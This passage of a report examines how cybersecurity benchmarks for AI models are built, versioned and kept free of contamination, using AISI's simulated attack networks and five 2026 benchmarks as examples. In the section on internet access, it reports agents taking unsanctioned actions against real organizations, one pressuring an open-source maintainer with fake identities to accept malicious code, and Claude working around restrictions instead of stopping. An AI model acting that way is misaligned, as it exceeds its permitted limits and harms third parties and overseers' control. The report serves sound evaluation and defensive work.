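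These two faults can reinforce each other, because a faulty test can reward contamination. If a test accepts only a function with the name that the original programmer chose, a model that remembers the original solution will pass, while a model that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail.

Something similar may have happened with a hacking benchmark. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The gap could come from contamination, harder vulnerabilities or both. Researchers could investigate by running an older model whose training ended before either set became public. If it did equally well on both, contamination would be the likelier explanation, but the comparison would be uninformative if it solved none of the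 tasks.

Even without contamination, a score of 100 percent is a problem because the test can no longer measure whether the next model is better.

### The cost of a working target

Replacing a worn-out test is slow because few known vulnerabilities become working tests. According to Nong and colleagues, the benchmark that kept only 23 of 448 known vulnerabilities started from about 2,500 sources. One reason is that 78.9 percent of vulnerabilities on the CVE list have no public demonstration of an attack, according to a study they cite.

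Preparing each vulnerability in CVE-Bench, which meant setting up the application and reproducing the attack, typically took 5 to 24 hours of work, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40. Forty tasks is still a small test. If an agent solves half of them, and the tasks are independent, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points.

A working attack takes effort to build, but it proves that the vulnerability exists, whereas labels for isolated functions are much less certain. Only 12 of the 24 datasets of working tests and exploits that Nong and colleagues reviewed are public, so other researchers often have to repeat the work.

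### AISI's simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones to measure partial progress. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack.

Results on a single range can vary widely by chance. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, compares two versions of Claude Mythos. The newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and the older one in three of ten. If both had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap of three or more successes would still occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. That result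 is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had solved that range.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger protection than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in. Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain control of the research section.

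These are the results, with the run counts from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

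Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent for the model's success rate on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI used the same company in every run. Any such report should also explain what "completed" means. It is reasonable to leave out a run that stops because the simulation crashes, but a run that stops because the agent has used up its budget is a failure and should be included in the total.

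Real attackers would face obstacles that the models did not. Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI system responded to attacks. In a real company, defenders would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, left out security updates from September 2026 onwards and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

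### A setup error in the version history

The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outer machines.

If this error gave all three models the same advantage, the comparison between them still holds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the extra access, so its failure is slightly stronger evidence of its limits. The two Astra models' successes are weaker evidence that they could break into a correctly configured network.

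AISI could record the error in a version history like this one, in which the version numbers and the later versions are invented:

| Version | State of the network | Results to list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | As tested for the December 2026 report. Known error: router settings give extra starting access | All published runs |
| 1.1 | Router corrected, nothing else changed | New runs of the same three models |
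| 2.0 | Newer security updates and active defenders | New runs, not comparable with version 1 |

Changing only the router in version 1.1 would show how much the extra access helped. If AISI also installed updates, nobody could tell which change had caused a lower score. The original results should stay in the record, with the error noted beside them. For example, the updated edition of Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's ranking of models by hacking ability, reproduces the original report unchanged and puts new tests in an addendum, which marks where they replace the old rankings.

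### What outsiders can check

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) links to a full technical report, but the Zero Energy network is private. Readers can check whether AISI's conclusions follow from its figures and stated conditions, but they cannot repeat a run or search the settings for further mistakes. Researchers found the errors in CICIDS2017 because they had the raw packets. With Zero Energy, they depend on AISI to find and disclose errors, as it did with the router.

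Publishing the network could help attackers, and it would let developers train models on it. AISI could instead publish checksums of the machine images, settings and scorer now, then release the files when the range is no longer useful for testing. The checksums would not reveal how to attack the network, and anyone could later use them to confirm that the released files are the ones AISI tested. Before the release, other institutes could run the range under a confidentiality agreement.

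### When agents can reach the real internet

In an earlier comparison of two ranges, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

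A setup error contributed here too. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within its intended limits. The error does not fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

Internet access also made the experiment less reliable as a measurement. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them, so those runs were not independent. Anyone repeating the test would also start with different content online.

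AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By October 1, it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic reported similar problems on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

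Removing internet access changes the test, so the benchmark needs a new version number. An agent that cannot look anything up may do worse than a real attacker using the same model. A frozen local copy of common tools and documentation would make up for some of the lost access and ensure that every run uses the same versions.

### Public, withheld or renewed

A public task set is best for comparing methods because any team can run it and check it for mistakes. Once the solutions are online, it is poor evidence of a new model's abilities unless the evaluators can show that the model did not train on them.

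Withholding a test reduces contamination but does not keep the test difficult. The models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. A withheld test can also leak when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives the text of the test. The tester therefore needs an agreement that the developer will not train on it.

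Another disadvantage of a single range is that results can jump from no successes to complete success, whereas a large suite shows more gradual progress. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular ran its own suite of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent).

Regularly renewing the tasks protects against contamination if each new task is more recent than the model's training data, but it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Testing one unchanged reference model in every round would help. Suppose this model solves 30 percent of the tasks in the first round and 20 percent in the second. The second round may be harder, but with 40 tasks per round the standard error of the difference is nearly 10 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Small renewed sets therefore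 need either more tasks or, as one 2026 proposal recommends, a core of tasks that stays the same in every round.

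## What a reproducible release contains: five benchmarks from 2026

Maintainers have to record which items, labels and rules produced each score, whether they publish a test, withhold it or renew it. Five benchmarks from 2026 keep this record in different ways. Three concern security. The other two come from the neighboring fields of hardware verification and power-system protection and contain no attacks. This section includes them because they handle two problems that security benchmarks share: keeping variants of an item together and deciding when a change needs a new version number.

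### Five releases and their tasks

- **VPre-Bench.** Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, collected 5,581 early reports of software vulnerabilities, such as bug reports and mailing-list posts. A model has to predict the official severity score, from 0 to 10, which appeared 38 days later on average.
- **A benchmark of model scanners.** Loading a machine-learning model saved in Python's Pickle format can run code hidden in the file. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners that look for such code.
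- **MaliciousSkillBench.** AI agents can install "Skills", packages of instructions that may include scripts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless Skills from public sources.
- **EquivSVA.** Chip designers write assertions, short formal statements of how a circuit must behave. Aditi (2026), in *EquivSVA*, released 480 small circuit designs for testing whether language models write correct ones.
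- **EvEMTBench.** Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *EvEMTBench*, used simulated voltage and current recordings to test models that detect and locate faults in power grids.

| Benchmark | Which items stay together | What the release records |
|---|---|---|
| VPre-Bench | Reports with the same vulnerability or identical text | Manifest, checksums, random seed, overlap checks |
| Model scanners | Renamed copies of one file | Manifest, checksums, scanner versions, 510 run records |
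| MaliciousSkillBench | Depends on the split: similar Skills, or all Skills from a source | Source revisions, checksums, several splits, licenses |
| EquivSVA | Four designs with the same behavior | Manifest, split file, generators, validation scripts |
| EvEMTBench | All excerpts from one simulation | Splits and their checksums, code version, rules for new versions |

### Grouping related items

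Ma and colleagues linked two reports if they concerned the same vulnerability or had identical text, and kept linked reports together in the training, validation or test set. If report A shares a vulnerability with B, and B has the same text as C, all three go in the same set. This gave 4,257 training, 473 validation and 851 test reports. According to the manifest, no vulnerability or exact text appears in two sets, but this check would miss differently worded reports of similar flaws. The split is random rather than by date, although the vulnerabilities span 2002 to 2025. A split by date would be a better test of a system meant to warn about new vulnerabilities.

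EquivSVA contains 480 designs in 120 families, each with four designs that do the same thing but are written differently. Aditi kept each family together when splitting the dataset, putting 72 families in the training part and 24 each in the development (validation) and test parts. If the designs had been split at random in the same proportions, about 94 percent of the test designs would have had at least one equivalent design in training. Aditi also assigned families used in earlier prototype work to training, in case that work had influenced the prompts or models. However, an audit found a few families that resemble each other, and the split does not keep similar families together.

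EvEMTBench has even closer duplicates. Oelhaf and colleagues cut each half-second recording into 50-millisecond excerpts, with a new one starting every 5 milliseconds. This gives 91 excerpts per recording, and each shares 90 percent of its measurements with the next. They therefore split the data by simulation instead of by excerpt.

MaliciousSkillBench shows how much results can depend on which samples are kept together when the data is split. The best of three text classifiers had an average F1 over the two classes of 0.932 on a random split and 0.916 when similar malicious Skills stayed together. When Wang and colleagues held out whole sources, its F1 fell to 0.665. The classifier still found 95.6 percent of the malicious Skills, but its false positive rate rose from 9.4 to 62.4 percent, apparently because it had learned what harmless Skills look like in particular collections. The release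 includes the assignments for each split, so other teams can test new detectors on all of them.

### What 510 run records reveal

Lan and colleagues ran three scanners on 170 files, for a total of 510 runs. For each run, they kept the raw output and a reviewed decision about what it meant. They counted renamed copies of a file as one family, which left 70 malicious families, 65 harmless ones, and ten damaged ones without a label.

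One scanner, ModelScan, had a perfect F1 on the families it judged, but it gave no judgment on 68 of the 135 labeled ones. The published counts make it possible to calculate a second F1 that treats every malicious family without a judgment as missed:

| Scanner | Malicious families found (of 70) | Harmless families flagged (of 65) | Labeled families not judged | F1 on judged families | F1 with unjudged malware as missed |
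|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

ModelScan drops from first place to last. If a paper reported only the first F1, readers would not see this change, and without the counts they could not correct the result.

The records also help to explain failures. ModelScan's analysis was incomplete for more than half of the families. Timeouts cannot be the main cause, because 95 percent of its runs took no more than about 16 seconds, well under the limit of 60 seconds per file. Readers can look for the main cause in the raw output.

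Another team could also change the definition of success and rescore the runs without repeating them. For example, the false alarms from ModelAudit and Fickling were warnings about harmless files that stored data in a potentially dangerous way. A company that bans all such files would count these warnings as correct.

Details that researchers do not save at the time usually cannot be recovered later. Lan and colleagues did not save details of the processor, memory or storage, so their timings cannot be compared with those from another computer. For VPre-Bench, five graduate students labeled tens of thousands of sentences as relevant or irrelevant to a vulnerability, but Ma and colleagues did not keep each person's labels. The final labels are available, but nobody can measure how often the annotators agreed.

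### When part of the data has to stay private

Wang and colleagues drew on 13 sources with different terms. Seven use the permissive MIT license, one allows only academic research, one forbids commercial use and one gives no terms at all. The benchmark therefore separates the information needed to repeat a test from the original packages:

- For every Skill, it publishes an identifier, label, checksum, source revision and split.
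- It publishes the exact instruction text of 9,735 Skills. The other five contain passwords or similar secrets, so it publishes cleaned versions.
- It republishes complete packages only where the source's terms and its own safety rules allow this. For the rest, users get checksums and, for some sources, instructions for fetching the originals.

The detectors in the paper read only the instruction text, so other teams can repeat those tests almost exactly. They may not be able to test a detector that also examines scripts, because some packages are available only from the original source. Publishing the text also carries some legal risk, because the source without stated terms has not clearly given permission.

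Fetching data from the original source works only if the source still has it. One paper reported more than 3,000 Skills with backdoors, but its official repository contained three. Another source's documentation listed 350 items, but the fixed revision had 347. Wang and colleagues recorded these differences and did not try to recreate the missing items.

Wang and colleagues also found 34 Skills labeled both malicious and harmless. In one case, four records from the same source contained an identical file, two labeled malicious and two harmless. The labels may have described the test around the file rather than the file itself, so both could be correct. The researchers left out all 34 Skills, which is safer than choosing a label by majority vote but probably removes some of the hardest cases.

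### Which changes need a new version

MaliciousSkillBench and EvEMTBench both publish rules for later changes. Those of MaliciousSkillBench are simple enough to fit in a table:

| Change | Effect on the version |
|---|---|
| Clearer documentation | Entry in the change log only |
| New information about a license | May change which files are available, but not which items belonged to the old version |
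| Corrected label or content | New release |
| Source added, removed or updated | New release |
| New split or test procedure | New version of the procedure, with the old split still available |
| Result for a new detector | No new data version |

EvEMTBench requires a new version if its maintainers change the labels, the choice of valid excerpts, the measurements a model may use, the scoring or the split. They can add a power grid or another baseline without affecting existing results.

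EvEMTBench's current release is 1.1.0, but the splits and scores for models trained and tested on the same grid did not change, so they are still numbered 1.0.0. The splits used for training on many grids, and all results that depend on them, are numbered 1.1.0. This avoids rerunning experiments unnecessarily, but a citation of only "EvEMTBench 1.1.0" could refer to either set. Oelhaf and colleagues ask authors to give the version of each part they use.

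Version numbers also have no universal meaning. Many software projects change the first number when an update breaks compatibility and the second when they add something. EvEMTBench, however, changed only the second number for results that depend on a different split, so readers need the written versioning rule as well as the number.

### A ten-item example

Suppose a team releases ten short scripts, labeled malicious or harmless, and asks detectors to classify them. Scripts in the same family share code. The team's manifest looks like this, with only the first four characters of each invented checksum:

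| Item | Family | Label | Split | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s01 | A | Malicious | Training | 8f2c |
| s02 | A | Malicious | Training | 41d7 |
| s03 | B | Malicious | Training | c09e |
| s04 | C | Harmless | Training | 73ab |
| s05 | C | Harmless | Training | e518 |
| s06 | D | Harmless | Training | 2b64 |
| s07 | E | Malicious | Test | 96f0 |
| s08 | E | Malicious | Test | d3a1 |
| s09 | F | Harmless | Test | 05ce |
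| s10 | G | Harmless | Test | ba72 |

No family appears in both parts. The release also has a preprocessing recipe:

1. Check each file against its checksum.
2. Read it as UTF-8 text and convert all line endings to the same form.
3. Delete comments.
4. Run version 1.2 of the feature extractor, which counts lines and web addresses.
5. Compare the resulting feature table with its published checksum.

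If a different version of the extractor produced different features, as parser updates did with EMBER, the last step would reveal it. The team also prints the manifest's own checksum in its paper, because otherwise someone could change a label without changing any script.

Under its version rule, the first number changes whenever a score could change, the second for additions that leave old scores valid, and the third for documentation. A detector that flags s07 and s09 and passes s08 and s10 is right about s07 and s10, so its accuracy is 50 percent.

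Later, an analyst discovers that s09 steals passwords. The team changes its label to "malicious" and releases version 2.0.0. The script's checksum stays the same, but the manifest's checksum changes. Then the owner of s08 objects to its publication, and the team removes it in version 3.0.0. The detector's four original decisions now give these scores:

| Version | Change | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
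|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | First release | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 1.0.1 | Spelling corrected in the documentation | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 2.0.0 | s09 relabeled as malicious | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 3.0.0 | s08 withdrawn on legal grounds | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The detector has not improved. A paper could make the same mistake less obviously by comparing a new detector's 90 percent on version 3.0.0 of a larger benchmark with an old detector's 75 percent on version 2.0.0.

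The old scores stay in the record under their old versions. Anyone can recalculate them from the saved decisions and the old manifests, which the team leaves unchanged, with s08's label and checksum still listed. The team explains the removal in the change log of version 3.0.0. Nobody can run a new detector on the complete version 1.0.0 without a lawful copy of s08, so researchers who lack one have to compare old and new detectors on the three remaining test items. They can do this only because the team saved the old detector's decision on each item as well as its overall score of 50 percent.

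If the mistake had been in a training label, such as s03's, the saved decisions would still be scored the same way. But a detector trained on the corrected label might decide differently, so the team would still need a new version. If s08 contained personal data, the team might have to delete the file and other records of it, perhaps including its description in old manifests.

### Identifiers, copies, containers and Croissant

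A manifest describes a release but does not keep it available or make its software run. Researchers use several other tools for that:

| Tool | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier, such as a DOI | A link that the repository can redirect if the data moves | Whether the files behind the link have changed |
| Archived copy | Access after the project's own page disappears | Errors in the data |
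| Container | The same programs and software libraries | Outside services, and differences between computers |
| Datasheet (a structured description of a dataset) | Information about its source, purpose and labeling | Whether that information is correct |
| Croissant file | Files, fields, version and license in a form that software can read | Whether the labels are right or the split leaks |

A DOI helps a reader find a file, and a checksum then shows whether it is the right one. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, note that machine-learning datasets often have no persistent identifier and are available only on GitHub or a personal page. None of the five 2026 releases gives a DOI for the data in its availability statement. EvEMTBench's recordings are behind a university file-sharing link, and EquivSVA has a frozen release on GitHub,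 which the repository's owner could still delete. MaliciousSkillBench is on Hugging Face, which can issue DOIs for datasets.

Missing version numbers have caused problems even with famous datasets. Several versions of Iris, a table of flower measurements used to test classifiers, circulated for years with different values, so published scores on it are not necessarily comparable. The documentation for a 1994 dataset of German bank customers mixed up the codes of eight variables. A researcher donated a corrected dataset in 2019, but by then the faulty one was already in wide use. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories assign a new version number whenever a data file changes, explain the change and name a person who will answer questions.

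Lin and colleagues point out that a container is not enough to make a test reproducible if the test also relies on an outside service, a model that its developer updates or a package that can change online. These limits matter especially for AI agents.

Croissant is a metadata format from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and their checksums, gives the meaning of each column and can describe the splits, so a program can load the data without custom code. For the ten scripts, it could record that the "label" column has two values and that s07 to s10 form the test part, but it could not reveal that s09 has the wrong label.

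### What conferences require and what papers report

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant files mandatory for new datasets in its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025. USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, has a separate artifact evaluation, in which reviewers examine code and data and can award badges for materials that are available, that work, and that reproduce the paper's main results. These checks are useful but can miss leakage between training and test data.

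*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check documentation in 56,800 papers published at five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the non-theoretical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

Progress on splits was slower. The share of papers that specified their splits rose by about 2.2 percentage points a year until 2018, but by only 0.4 points a year from 2019, when NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist. The trends at individual conferences, in percentage points per year, differ:

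| Conference | Before its checklist or guideline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| AAAI | +5.1 | −3.2 |
| IJCAI | +3.9 | −2.2 |
| ICLR | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| ICML | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The checklists probably did not cause the declines. ICML's second period has only two years, so its trend is the difference between those two years, and ICLR introduced only an optional statement. But the figures give little reason to think that a checklist alone makes authors describe their splits. Describing a split is also a lower standard than publishing it.

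Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent. They did not rerun any papers, but assumed that 86 percent of those with open code and data are reproducible, because an earlier study had reproduced six of seven such papers. With only seven papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 49 to 97 percent, so the estimate is much less certain than the figures for shared code and data.

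### A stable core, a withheld set and a refresh track

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a compromise between frozen and renewed benchmarks that combines a stable core, a withheld test set and a documented series of updates. They do not specify sizes or procedures, but a simple version could work like this.

The maintainers collect 400 tasks, publish a random 200 as the core, which never changes, and withhold the rest. Each year they publish 100 new tasks in a separate, numbered release. Researchers use the core to compare a new method with old ones, the withheld set to look for contamination, and the yearly releases to measure performance on recent problems.

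Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the core and 65 percent of the withheld set. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the maintainers divided the tasks at random, the two sets should be equally hard. The model's developers probably trained it on the public tasks or tuned it to them.

All five benchmarks from 2026 have public test items, so they resemble the stable core. Oelhaf and colleagues expect that EvEMTBench may eventually need hidden test data for competitions. Some of the others could add new tasks fairly easily. EquivSVA has programs that generate new families from written specifications, and VPre-Bench's maintainers could collect new vulnerability reports and wait for their official scores. MaliciousSkillBench depends on other researchers to find and label new malicious Skills, so its maintainers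 have less control over when they can update it.

### The cost of maintenance and who pays it

Teams should calculate checksums and save each detector's decisions before release because lost records may be impossible to reconstruct. A program can calculate 10,000 checksums quickly, and each detector's decisions need only a small file.

Corrections take more work. If Aditi changes one EquivSVA family, validating it takes 17 formal checks, and validating the whole dataset took 2,040. If Wang and colleagues correct a label, they may have to recalculate checksums, conflicts, splits and scores. A withheld test takes the most work, because someone has to run other people's models on it as long as it is in use.

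Research grants pay for projects and rarely last as long as a successful benchmark, which may stay in use for decades. The German Research Foundation funded the EvEMTBench project, for example, and Chinese national and provincial programs funded the work on VPre-Bench. Companies can also lose interest, and Elastic has already archived the original EMBER repository. Longjohn and colleagues describe how to divide responsibility for long-term maintenance as an unsolved problem. They suggest that citation and download counts could help funders see a dataset's value.

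When nobody funds central maintenance, users have to correct the dataset themselves, as several teams separately did with CICIDS2017. A single maintainer might have cost less overall, but no individual team had a reason to fund one. Conferences could help by giving credit for corrections as well as new datasets, and companies that advertise their scores on a benchmark could help fund its upkeep. Maintainers would then need clear rules to prevent sponsors from influencing the test or seeing withheld items.

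A team without long-term funding should promise less maintenance. It can place a complete, frozen version in a public archive with a DOI, name a contact and state that it plans no updates. Other researchers can publish corrections under a new name and link them to the original. This takes the team little work after release, and others can still check old results even if the project ends.
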